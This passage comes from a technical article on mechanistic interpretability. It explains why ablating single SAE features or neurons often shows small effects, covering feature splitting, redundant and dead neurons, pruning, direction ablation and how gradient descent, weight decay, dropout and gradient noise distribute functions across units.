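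A significant effect can still be small. About half of the features tested were for content nouns, and only 13 per cent of these changed their token's logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58 per cent of features for numbers and digits. A change of 0.1 alters the token's odds by about 10 per cent. Effects were also larger in later layers. With one family of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the average drop in the logit was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Removing early features disturbed the layers that followed more.

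These results are consistent with the finding that most features are weak. The breakdown by type of word covers 26,594 features, under 1 per cent of those analysed, and the method used to select them favoured features likely to affect a logit. But this selection does not explain the whole effect. When Cho and colleagues compared single-token features with others whose write directions were equally close to a token's embedding, the difference remained significant in eight of nine tests.

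Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured larger effects by testing each feature on the prompt that activated it most. They used only the features' weights to select those that promote or recognise a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing such a feature changed the logit of its main token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing another feature that was active at the same position and had an equally long write vector changed the same logit by 0.02 to 0.13.

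The control features were weak only by this measure, and some features have their effects elsewhere in the network. Liu and Deng also identified features that write in directions the next layer's attention heads use to compute their attention patterns. Removing one of these features changed the targeted attention pattern far more than removing a matched control, with median ratios from 9 to more than 2,000. A study that records only the logit of one associated token could count such a feature as inactive.

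### Effects that change with the context

A feature may also matter on every prompt but affect different tokens each time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with three kinds of SAE. They removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts, and for each context c they recorded a vector with one entry per token in the vocabulary:

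Δ(c) = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

They then averaged the cosine between Δ(c) and Δ(c′) over all pairs of contexts. The average is 1 if removal always shifts the logits in the same direction, and close to 0 if the shifts are unrelated.

Features with one consistent direction were rare. Of the features linked to a city's country, only 25 of the 10,632 with enough usable contexts had a single consistent direction. About a fifth showed some simpler structure, usually a small number of directions. Hoang and colleagues also selected features that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule given in the prompt. Only 3 of these 239 cases had a consistent direction.

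In a task where the model had to find a cue in the prompt and produce its label, removing nine features in the second group together cut accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent. Removing nine similarly active features left accuracy at 94 per cent on average.

A feature can be important without having a fixed effect. For example, a feature that helps the model copy will raise the logit for "apple" in one prompt and for "car" in another, so its average effect on either logit is small. The margin avoids this problem because it uses the right answer for each prompt.

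### Separating the dictionary from the network

Feature splitting, where a wider SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones, is the most direct way for a dictionary to produce weak features. Suppose a feature is active on 1 per cent of tokens and removing it changes the output by 0.1 each time. Its average effect across all tokens is 0.001. If a wider SAE splits it into ten features, each active in a tenth of those contexts, each has an average effect of 0.0001. With a threshold of 0.0005, the original feature counts as important but none of the ten do, although their combined average effect is still 0.001.

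Splitting may explain a dip in Sarkar and Deka's results. Causal capacity fell from 328 features in the smallest SAE to 171 at a width of 65,536, then began to recover in wider SAEs. Sarkar and Deka attribute the dip to splitting, but they had not kept the decoder weights needed to check whether the weak features pointed in similar directions.

They also changed the SAE while keeping the network fixed. When they replaced the trained encoder, the part of the SAE that decides which features are active, with a random one, the number of features above the threshold rose from 328 to 3,040. The count therefore depends as much on the SAE as on the layer.

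A dictionary can also contain a feature that has the right direction but is never active at the right time. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to compress 32 known features into 8 numbers and then restore them. It kept 22 of them well. A good SAE found a closely matching direction for all 22, but two of the matching SAE features were never active when the true feature was present, despite cosines above 0.999.

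The network had stored these two as the exact opposites of two others. The SAE gave each pair one feature, and since an SAE activation cannot be negative, that feature was active for only one member of the pair. Removing it had no effect on the other member, although the network represented that member and restored it in its output. Bal ran the same check with 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 small. Seven concepts had a good match, and one of the matching features was never active. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common this is.

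Reconstruction error can also distort a feature's measured effect. An SAE only approximates the activation h, so h = ĥ + e, where ĥ is the reconstruction and e is the error. If a researcher removes a feature from ĥ and compares the output with the original model's, the measured effect includes the loss of e. Hoang and colleagues avoided this by comparing with the output from the intact ĥ. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* instead adds e back. But if e contains some of the same information as the feature, that part survives the ablation, and the feature looks less important than the information it carries.

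Four tests can help to show whether a weak feature reflects the dictionary or the network:

| Test | Expected if the network does not use the property | Expected if the dictionary hides its use |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the directions that carry the property, without using an SAE | Output unchanged | Output changes |
| Remove all features with similar write directions together | Output unchanged | Output changes if the property was split |
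| Train a different SAE on the same activations | Features for the property are weak again | Some have clear effects |
| Remove the property from the reconstruction error as well | Output unchanged | Output changes if the error carried it |

Amnesic probing is an example of the test in the first row. Its result applies only to the layer tested, since an earlier layer may already have used the information.

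A large effect from joint removal can also mean that the network itself holds several copies of a feature. Nearly parallel write directions within one layer suggest splitting, while copies in unrelated directions or in different layers are more likely to be the network's own.

Comparing SAEs on the same network already provides some evidence. In Gemma-3-1B, Cho and colleagues found significant effects from single-token features in 9 of 26 layers with one family of SAEs and in 18 of 25 with another. They also removed each feature and read a prediction directly from the same layer. The rank of the feature's token stayed within about twice its original value for 91 per cent of features in the first family and 68 per cent in the second. Later layers could not have compensated for the removal at that point, so something else in the same activation vector must have kept the token's rank up.

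The largest contrast in the study is harder to interpret. For a third family of SAEs, the rank held up for 96 to 98 per cent of features, but Cho and colleagues obtained those figures on two Llama-based models, not on Gemma, so the difference could come from the SAEs, the models or both. Circuits made of neurons avoid this uncertainty because a neuron is part of the network itself.

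## Copies and silent units in networks larger than their task needs

A neuron can also have a small effect because the network has more neurons than its task requires. The extra neurons may copy others, cancel one another, or contribute nothing. A network can contain any mixture of these and still compute the same function, but the mixture determines what happens when a researcher removes a single neuron.

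### The algebra of spare units

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, worked out which mixtures are possible. They start from a network with one hidden layer of m units,

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁ · x) + a₂σ(w₂ · x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ · x)

where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i, aᵢ holds its outgoing weights, and σ is a fixed, smooth nonlinear function. For a transformer neuron, these are the read weights and the write weights. Two changes shrink the network but leave its function the same:

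- If w₁ = w₂, the two units always have equal activations, so one unit with the outgoing weight a₁ + a₂ can replace them.
- If a₁ = 0, unit 1 contributes nothing, whatever its activation, and can go.

Reversing the same steps adds units. A unit can split into copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original weight. The network can also gain a group of units that have identical incoming weights, of any value, and outgoing weights that add up to zero. Şimşek and colleagues call the members of such a group "zero-type" neurons. A group of one is a disconnected unit, with an outgoing weight of 0.

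Suppose that a task needs one unit with an outgoing weight of 1, and that the network has three. Their formula gives ten possible arrangements. In the examples below, every unit has an activation of 1 on the input in question, and the output is always 1:

| Arrangement | Number of ways | Example of outgoing weights | Drop in output when each unit is removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
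| Two copies and a disconnected unit | 3 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| The needed unit and two disconnected units | 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| The needed unit and a cancelling pair | 3 | 1, 2, −2 | 1, 2, −2 |

With ten units for a task that needs four, the formula gives about 20.5 million arrangements, many of which differ only in the order of the units.

A unit's causal weight therefore depends on the arrangement as well as the function, so it can change while the function stays fixed. For example, we can change a disconnected unit's incoming weights to match those of the needed unit without affecting the output, because the disconnected unit's outgoing weight is 0. We can then gradually move the outgoing weight from the needed unit to its copy, keeping the sum at 1. The output stays the same throughout, but the original unit's causal weight falls from 1 to 0.

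Removing one copy of this kind removes exactly its share of the output, because the other copies don't compensate. The interaction between any two copies is 0, as it was for the sum of A and B earlier, but not for their maximum. A copy has a small effect only if its share is small, or if something later in the network compensates for the loss or is unaffected by it. Cancelling pairs, by contrast, can make unneeded units look important. Removing either member alone has a large effect, yet removing both changes nothing, so a large effect doesn't prove that the task required the unit.

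### Copies in networks trained on a known function

The algebra does not determine which arrangement training will reach. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 networks with ten hidden units each to imitate a fixed network with four. All 50 matched it almost perfectly. Each of their 500 hidden units was either a copy of one of the four original units or a member of a zero-type group. Of the zero-type units, 34 were disconnected, 54 belonged to cancelling pairs, and the rest belonged to larger groups.

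Şimşek and colleagues also proved that no other exact solutions exist for a certain class of smooth functions σ, provided that the training data cover every possible input. The proof does not extend to the ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights does not change the network's output, so there are more equivalent networks to consider.

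Larger networks rarely match their training data exactly. According to *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023), imperfectly trained networks contain approximate copies of the needed units and other units whose incoming weights point in arbitrary directions. The needed units recur in networks trained separately on the same function, but the others differ from network to network. To reconstruct the original network, the method therefore groups the units of many networks by their incoming weights, discards any group whose members' weights point in different directions, and merges each remaining group into one unit. The recurrence of needed units may also help explain why the GPT-2 neurons that recur in separately trained copies of the model matter more than those that do not.

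### How spare units multiply with width

For most tasks nobody knows how many units a network needs, but researchers can widen a network and see what the additional units do. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Frivolous Units*, did this with image classifiers, building most designs at a quarter, half, one, two and four times their standard width. Their hardware could not train Inception-v3 at the two largest sizes, so they also built versions of it in which only a single layer varied in width. Accuracy did not fall as the networks grew. They then measured two kinds of unit that a narrower network could do without:

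- Prunable units are those that an experimenter can remove together with little change to the output.
- Dependent units have activations that are a weighted sum of the activations of other units in the same layer. Removing one without changing the output may require adjusting the outgoing weights of the others. Casper and colleagues call these units redundant, but the word has a different meaning here.

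Being dependent and being prunable do not imply each other. Two copies of a unit with outgoing weights of 5 and −4 are dependent, and together they add 1 to the output when their activation is 1. Removing the first changes that contribution to −4, and removing the second changes it to 5, so neither is prunable. A disconnected unit whose activation is unlike that of any other unit is prunable but not dependent.

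Casper and colleagues measured prunable units by removing random sets of increasing size until 20 per cent of the test images received a different label. To count dependent units, they found the number of principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation in a layer, and subtracted it from the number of units. The table shows the average factor by which each quantity grew when the width doubled. A factor above 2 means it grew faster than the network.

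| Networks | Prunable units | Dependent units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 and Inception-v3, on ImageNet | 3.15 to 3.86 | 1.79 to 2.20 |
| AlexNet and ResNet56, on CIFAR-10 with true or random labels | 1.97 to 2.69 | 2.21 to 2.59 |

On ImageNet, widening the networks mainly added prunable units, while on CIFAR-10 the numbers of prunable and dependent units both usually grew faster than the network. AlexNets initialised with low-variance weights developed more prunable units, and those initialised with high-variance weights developed more dependent ones. Both kinds also appeared in networks that had only memorised random labels, so their presence doesn't show that a network has learned something general.

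The test for prunable units measures how well a network tolerates random damage. If half the units in a layer do nothing, a random fifth of the layer will still include many useful ones, so the test could miss most of the spare units. The threshold is also lenient, since a network that changes its answer on a fifth of the images no longer computes quite the same function. The units in neither category also became more numerous with width, though they less than doubled each time, so a wide network is not just a narrow one with spare units added.

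### Information spread across a layer

A layer can contain the same information many times over even if no two of its neurons are copies. For example, each neuron in a layer of 2,000 might compute a different weighted sum of the same 50 numbers. The activations of almost any 50 neurons would then be enough to work out all 50 numbers, and therefore the other 1,950 activations.

Something similar happens in image classifiers. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) took networks trained on ImageNet, chose neurons at random from the layer before the output, and trained linear probes on them for other image tasks. On CIFAR-10, a probe on 20 per cent of the 2,048 neurons in this layer of a ResNet50 came within 5 per cent of the accuracy of a probe on the full layer. Different random selections gave nearly the same result.

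They also measured what share of the neurons they could discard at random while the probe kept at least 90 per cent of its full-layer accuracy:

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
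| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

The number of spare neurons depends heavily on the task. A ResNet50 can lose 90 per cent of the neurons in its final layer when classifying CIFAR-10 images, but only 20 per cent when classifying flowers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more neurons. Retraining the network with a narrower final layer considerably reduced this redundancy, as expected if it depends on spare width. Keeping only a small subset of neurons also harmed some classes more than others.

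Nanda and colleagues compared random neurons with principal components to explain why random selections work. Above a certain size, a random set of k neurons did about as well as the first k principal components, the directions along which the layer varies most. This is consistent with many neurons mixing the same few underlying quantities. Training methods that discourage correlation between neurons made little difference.

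These experiments measure what a new classifier can recover, because each probe learned its own weights for the neurons it received. The network's later layers have fixed weights, so they might fail if 80 per cent of their inputs were removed.

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues reported even larger shares for two language models, BERT and XLNet, in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020). They grouped neurons whose activations rose and fell together over some 44,000 tokens of text, kept one random neuron from each group, and trained a new classifier on only those neurons for each of eleven language tasks. Average accuracy stayed the same after they discarded 85 per cent of BERT's neurons and 92 per cent of XLNet's.

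The "neurons" here are the numbers in each layer's output, not MLP neurons. BERT has 768 of them in each of 13 layers, or 9,984 in all. Because a transformer passes its residual stream from layer to layer, the same position in neighbouring layers' outputs will often hold similar values. This may partly explain why, under a stricter definition, about 95 per cent of the groups contained only neurons from the same or adjacent layers.

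Many of the discarded neurons were not close copies either. Dalvi and colleagues defined the distance between two neurons as 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation, and obtained the figures of 85 and 92 per cent with a distance cutoff of 0.7. Neurons with a correlation of only 0.3 could therefore share a group, even though each accounts for just 9 per cent of the other's variance. The classifiers still performed well, probably because the tasks needed little of the information in the layers. For several tasks, fewer than 100 selected neurons were enough to keep 97 per cent of the performance.

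### Dead neurons

Some neurons contribute nothing because they are never active. They are easiest to identify in models that use the ReLU, where an inactive neuron's activation is exactly 0, so setting it to zero changes nothing.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted dead neurons in OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They called a neuron dead if it stayed inactive across more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, legal documents, mathematics and other text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70 per cent of the neurons were dead. Larger models had more dead neurons, and nearly all were in the first half of the network.

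The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons. Unlike the others, it applies layer normalisation, which rescales activations, after each attention and MLP block instead of before it. A small design difference can therefore determine whether a model has dead neurons.

A neuron that Voita and colleagues count as dead may still be useful. If a neuron is active on 1.5 of every 10 million tokens, a random sample of 20 million tokens has about a 5 per cent chance of containing none of those tokens. OPT was trained on 180 billion tokens, so such a neuron would have been active about 27,000 times during training. It could respond to a rare name or an unusual piece of code.

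Many of the remaining neurons in these early layers are highly specialised. The largest model has 5,351 that respond to only one to five tokens each, usually variants of one word, such as "school", "schools" and "schooling". These token detectors are mostly not copies of one another, because each layer tends to detect tokens that the previous layers do not. All layers together cover more than 10,000 tokens, although no single layer covers more than about 1,500. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons that respond to a token's position in the text divide up the possible positions so neatly that Voita and colleagues consider none of them redundant. They inferred this from the activations, without removing any neurons, but it suggests that neurons of the same type need not be interchangeable.

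The OPT figures do not carry over directly to newer models. Most of these, including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral, use a design called SwiGLU, as *Prox* (2026) points out. A SwiGLU neuron has two lists of read weights, u and g, and its activation is

a = (u · x) × SiLU(g · x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A ReLU turns −5 into 0, but SiLU turns it into about −0.03. SwiGLU neurons therefore almost never have an activation of exactly 0, so researchers need another way to decide which ones are dead.

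Two studies of models related to these designs suggest that dead neurons have not disappeared. *Stochastic activations* (2025) examined models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, loosely based on Llama 3 but run with a ReLU after training. For a large fraction of the neurons, the read weights in the first matrix were less than a thousandth of the average size. Such a neuron stays nearly inactive on any ordinary text, so this criterion does not depend on which text the researchers sampled.

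*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with a penalty that pushes activations towards zero. At the recommended strength, more than 30 per cent of MLP neurons were inactive throughout a training step of about a million tokens. That is a twentieth of the sample Voita and colleagues used, so more of the neurons that rarely fire will be counted as dead. Neither study gives the share of dead neurons in an ordinary SwiGLU model, since one replaced the activation function and the other penalised activations.

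### What pruning shows

Pruning makes a network smaller by removing parts of it. Casper and colleagues cite work in which researchers removed the smallest weights and cut the number of parameters by a factor of ten or more. Results like this show that a smaller network can do the same task, but not that the removed parts had no effect, because pruning methods often adjust the parts that remain. Even so, people often treat pruning as proof that most of a network is unnecessary.

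In the earlier example with three copies, deleting the copy with an outgoing weight of 0.5 halves the output. If the experimenter also raises another copy's weight from 0.3 to 0.8, the output returns to 1. Fewer than three units can therefore represent the function, but with the original weights, deleting any of the three changes the output.

Units that a trained network no longer needs may have helped during training. When Şimşek and colleagues trained networks with five hidden units to imitate one with four, only some of the 50 starting points led to a perfect match. With 45 hidden units, training succeeded consistently.

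### Removing a direction instead of a unit

If many neurons each supply a small share of a feature, removing the feature's direction from the layer's output takes away all the shares at once. Let v be that direction, scaled to length 1, and let h be the layer's output. The experimenter replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · v)v

An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so the amount of the feature it contains is

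h · v = a₁(c₁ · v) + a₂(c₂ · v) + … + aₘ(cₘ · v)

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and cᵢ its write weights. Removing neuron 1 subtracts only the first term, while removing the direction subtracts the whole sum. If 200 neurons contribute equally, each supplies just 0.5 per cent of the feature.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) compared the two kinds of removal in a language model with 125 million parameters. Most of the hidden units in its MLP are conventional, but some multiply two numbers between 0 and 1, computing either A × B or A × (1 − B), which can be read as "A and B" or "A and not B".

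One unit in the first layer distinguishes frequent words and punctuation from content words. Removing its contribution changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. But removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction, and the damage was greatest on the frequent words. Removing a direction that marks sentence boundaries did 228 times as much damage as removing a random one. Oskin concludes that the unit is redundant rather than irrelevant, and that researchers who remove only single units will systematically underestimate what a network uses.

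The experiment supports the view that the model uses the feature, but the ratios don't show how large the effect is in absolute terms. Removing a random direction may do so little damage that 148 times as much is still modest. Removing a direction also removes part of every other feature that is not at right angles to it, so some of the damage may be unrelated to frequent words.

The comparison also does not show that the units can substitute for one another. If many small contributions simply added up, each unit would still have a tiny effect and the direction a large one. The units would not interact in that case, so only measuring the interaction between them can distinguish it from substitution.

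Oskin's measurements allow this check for whole blocks of the multiplying units, one block per layer. Removing all twelve blocks raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the effects of removing them one at a time added up to about 3.5. The difference of roughly 1.7 nats is a positive interaction, as expected if blocks compensate for each other's removal. Removing the first layer's block alone raised the loss by 2.23 nats, so only the other eleven had small separate effects.

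Backups could explain the excess, but so could the number of units removed. A model that loses this many units in every layer may do disproportionately badly whichever units they are. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen conventional units from each layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, nearly as much as removing all the multiplying units.

Spare capacity in this type of model seldom consisted of copies. Oskin checked three variants and found that the two inputs of a multiplying unit had become duplicates of each other in only 1 to 3 per cent of units. In 43 to 49 per cent, one input had become nearly constant, so the unit worked as an ordinary one with a single input.

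### Joint damage smaller than the sum

The opposite pattern appears in Geneformer, a transformer trained on records of which genes are active in individual cells. In the first of two experiments reported in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Ihor Kendiukhov removed each of 4,065 SAE features in one layer in turn and recorded the changes in features of three later layers. Only eight had no significant effect on any of those later features. The experiment was exhaustive for the layer, but it removed one feature at a time, so it cannot measure redundancy.

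The evidence for redundancy comes from much smaller tests, on 20 pairs and 8 triplets of features, most of them from the same biological pathway. For a triplet, the study computes

R = |d(A, B, C)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

where d is the change in a later feature, divided by its standard deviation, after the removal of the features in brackets. The typical ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets from one pathway. Kendiukhov interprets ratios below 1 as redundancy, and the lower figure for triplets as a sign that redundancy deepens as more features are removed.

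If the effects all have the same sign, a ratio below 1 means a negative interaction. For the two-unit examples at the start, the joint effect divided by the sum of the separate effects is:

- 2/(1 + 1) = 1 for the sum of A and B
- 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for the minimum
- 1/(0 + 0) for the maximum, which is infinite

The ratio is above 1 when components can replace each other. The ratios in Geneformer lie between the sum and the minimum, which is the range for components that depend on each other.

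The features in each triplet could plausibly depend on one another, since one came from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. If the earlier features help to activate the later ones, removing an early feature also removes part of what the later ones contribute. The third feature would then contribute little once the other two were gone, which would explain why removing it last made almost no difference.

Nor does the drop from 0.74 to 0.59 require deeper redundancy. Suppose that each feature has a separate effect of 1, made up of a part s that is lost as soon as any of the features is gone and a part u that is lost only with that feature. Then u + s = 1, and the ratio for a pair is (2u + s)/2. Setting this to 0.74 gives u = 0.48 and s = 0.52. For three features the same values give

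(3u + s)/3 = (1.44 + 0.52)/3 ≈ 0.65

So simple arithmetic explains most of the drop, since the third feature has the same dependence as the others. The remaining gap is small, given that the figures come from only eight triplets and that changes measured in standard deviations may not add up exactly even when the underlying effects do.

In the study, the joint effect exceeded the sum of the individual effects in only 7 of 5,000 cases (0.14 per cent). Backups would produce this pattern, so its rarity is evidence against interchangeable components in these triplets. A direct check would be to remove the features in layers 0 and 5 and record whether the one in layer 11 is still active. If it is not, the features work in series.

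## How training spreads a function over neurons and later concentrates it

Many arrangements of neurons compute the same function, and training determines which one a network ends up with. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient descent alone leaves a function spread over whatever copies exist at the start. Weight decay, dropout and the randomness of the steps can spread the function further or concentrate it. In Pythia language models, many neurons support a grammatical skill at first and far fewer do later, although the skill hardly changes.

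### Two copies under gradient descent

Take two units with the same incoming weights, so that both have activation h on every input, and let their outgoing weights be a₁ and a₂. Together they contribute (a₁ + a₂)h, so the loss L depends only on the sum s = a₁ + a₂. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂a₁ = ∂L/∂a₂ = dL/ds

With a learning rate η, each step subtracts η × dL/ds from both weights, so their sum changes but the difference a₁ − a₂ stays the same. Suppose a₁ starts at 0.03 and a₂ at 0.01, and the loss is lowest when they sum to 1. Training then ends with 0.51 and 0.49, and removing either unit reduces the output by about half. With 100 such copies, removing one would reduce it by about 1 per cent.

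Real networks train the incoming weights too. In a simple example, two ReLU units have incoming weights that point in the same direction and positive outgoing weights. A unit's strength is a·‖w‖, where a is its outgoing weight and ‖w‖ is the length of its incoming weight vector. The gradient for each layer's weights is proportional to the size of the other layer's weights. If a = ‖w‖ in both units at the start and the steps are small, each unit's strength therefore grows in proportion to itself, and training preserves the ratio of the strengths instead of their difference. Units that start with strengths of 0.03 and 0.01 end with 0.75 and 0.25, so both still contribute, but the one that started ahead supplies most of the output.

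### Weight decay and the split

Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared weights, which pulls every weight towards zero. If the penalty covers only the outgoing weights, it equals

(λ/2)(a₁² + a₂²) = (λ/4)[(a₁ + a₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)²]

where λ sets its strength. For a given sum, the penalty is lowest when a₁ = a₂. Each step also multiplies the difference by 1 − ηλ, so the split gradually becomes more equal.

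Usually the penalty covers both layers. A ReLU unit computes the same function if its incoming weights double and its outgoing weight halves, so we can look for the scaling with the lowest penalty. For any unit,

½(a² + ‖w‖²) ≥ |a|·‖w‖

and the two sides are equal when |a| = ‖w‖. Rescaling does not change |a|·‖w‖, so the lowest possible cost of a group of units is the sum of |a|·‖w‖ over its members, times λ. One unit with a strength of 1 costs 1, and two copies with a strength of 0.5 each cost 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Decay on both layers is therefore indifferent to how copies share a function. It does work against cancelling pairs, which add to the cost and contribute nothing to the output.

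The result changes again when a function runs through more layers. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, modelled circuits whose weights lie in κ layers and grow together. Multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ. An output of strength s therefore needs weights of size s^(1/κ), and the squared penalty grows as s^(2/κ). Suppose two equally good circuits share no weights and must produce an output of 1 between them:

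| Layers of weights in each circuit (κ) | Cost if one circuit produces everything | Cost if each produces half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.26 |

With three layers, two copies of a function have a larger weight decay penalty than one. Weight decay can therefore favour spreading a function, favour concentrating it, or make no difference, depending on how many layers of weights each copy has to itself. These comparisons use the smallest possible penalties, which training may not reach.

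### Dropout

Dropout sets each unit to zero with probability p at every training step and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average output the same. If unit i contributes cᵢ to an output with target y, and the loss is the squared error, the expected loss is

(y − Σcᵢ)² + [p/(1 − p)] × Σcᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary loss. For a given total output, the second term is lowest when all units contribute equally. With p = 0.5 and a total of 1, it equals 1 if one unit produces the whole output, 0.5 if two units contribute equally and 0.1 if ten do. Rescaling a unit's weights doesn't reduce this term, because it depends on what the unit contributes. Dropout therefore favours spreading even where weight decay favours neither spreading nor concentration.

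Experiments give a less simple picture. According to *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023), Morcos and colleagues found that dropout did not discourage image classifiers from relying on a few directions, whereas batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations and then applies a learned gain, spread useful features over many directions. This is compatible with the formula, because copies protect a network against losing random units but not against losing the direction they share. Copies also take up units, and Doshi and colleagues found that networks with very high dropout became effectively narrow and could no longer memorise all their training examples.

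### Gradient noise and identical neurons

In practice, each training step uses a small random batch of examples, which adds noise to the gradient. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin et al., 2023) showed that this noise can draw neurons towards two simple states. In one, all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are zero. In the other, two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights. Gradient descent cannot leave either state, because a neuron with zero weights on both sides receives no gradient (for activation functions that turn 0 into 0), and identical neurons receive identical gradients.

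The attraction arises because the noise shrinks as the network approaches such a state. Noise that is proportional to a quantity tends to reduce it: a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original value. For a single weight θ, with the simple state at θ = 0, the condition for attraction is

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

where L″ is the curvature of the loss and D measures the strength of the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If L″(0) is negative, the loss itself pushes θ away from zero, but strong enough noise can still hold it there. A neuron can therefore die even though the training loss would be lower if it stayed active.

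Chen and colleagues looked for these states in VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, both with a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. Several layers had large clusters of neurons that shared nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons. In VGG-16, the share of distinct neurons dropped sharply where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels, as if the noise had removed the extra capacity.

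They also kept training at a high learning rate after loss and accuracy had levelled off. The number of distinct neurons continued to fall, and the longer this phase lasted, the better the networks did on new images once the learning rate came down. Changing the batch size had more complicated effects than the formula suggests.

Ablating any one neuron in a large cluster of identical neurons would have a small effect, but Chen and colleagues compared weights and did not test this by ablation. Their theory covers feed-forward networks, although they expect much of it to apply to transformers.

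### Flat directions in the loss

In the two-copy example, we can raise a₁ and lower a₂ by the same amount without changing the loss. This is a flat direction, and a network with flat directions is called degenerate. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses flat directions to count a network's effective parameters. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. If V(ε) grows as ε^q for small ε, the effective number of parameters is 2q. For the loss ½(a₁ + a₂ − 1)², this region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so q = ½ and the two weights count as one parameter.

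Real networks contain few exact copies, so Bushnaq and colleagues keep ε at a small fixed size, which also counts directions that are nearly flat. They also replace the training loss with the difference between the outputs of the changed and the original network. Otherwise two networks that made different mistakes equally often would count as the same. They describe three structures that produce flat directions:

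- The activations of some units are weighted sums of the activations of others. Each such dependence frees as many weights as the next layer has units.
- The gradients that reach a layer depend on one another in the same way.
- Several ReLU units are active on exactly the same inputs, so the network can mix their weights without changing its output.

Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics behind this measure, predicts that learning favours solutions with fewer effective parameters because they occupy more of the space of possible weights. This would be another reason trained networks contain spare units. But the theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and its predictions apply directly only where the loss is lowest, so it supports this explanation of real networks only indirectly.

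Neurons can share a flat direction and still each have an effect. If two copies of a neuron each have an outgoing weight of 0.5, ablating one halves their combined output, because the other's weight stays at 0.5. An ablation study would therefore count two useful units, while the measure above counts one parameter.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose describing a network in coordinates that stay the same along its flat directions, hoping that irrelevant parts will drop out. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tests a version of this idea. In each layer, the method discards directions along which the activations hardly vary and directions that hardly affect the next layer, then rotates the rest to reduce the number of interactions between layers. In a network trained on modular addition and in a small image classifier, the new directions were more relevant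 to the computation than principal components. In GPT-2 small and a small model trained on children's stories, they were no easier to interpret. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which may be false for language models.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, which looks for directions in the weights that an experimenter can remove on some inputs but not on others. This could suit neurons that rarely matter, since changing their weights has little effect on the output for almost every input.

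### Agreement in Pythia: the behaviour settles before the neurons do

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed the neurons behind subject-verb agreement ("The key to the cabinet is", "The keys to the cabinet are") through training. They used Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters, and ten versions of Pythia-410M trained with different random seeds. All of these models have published checkpoints, which are copies saved at various points during the 143,000 training steps.

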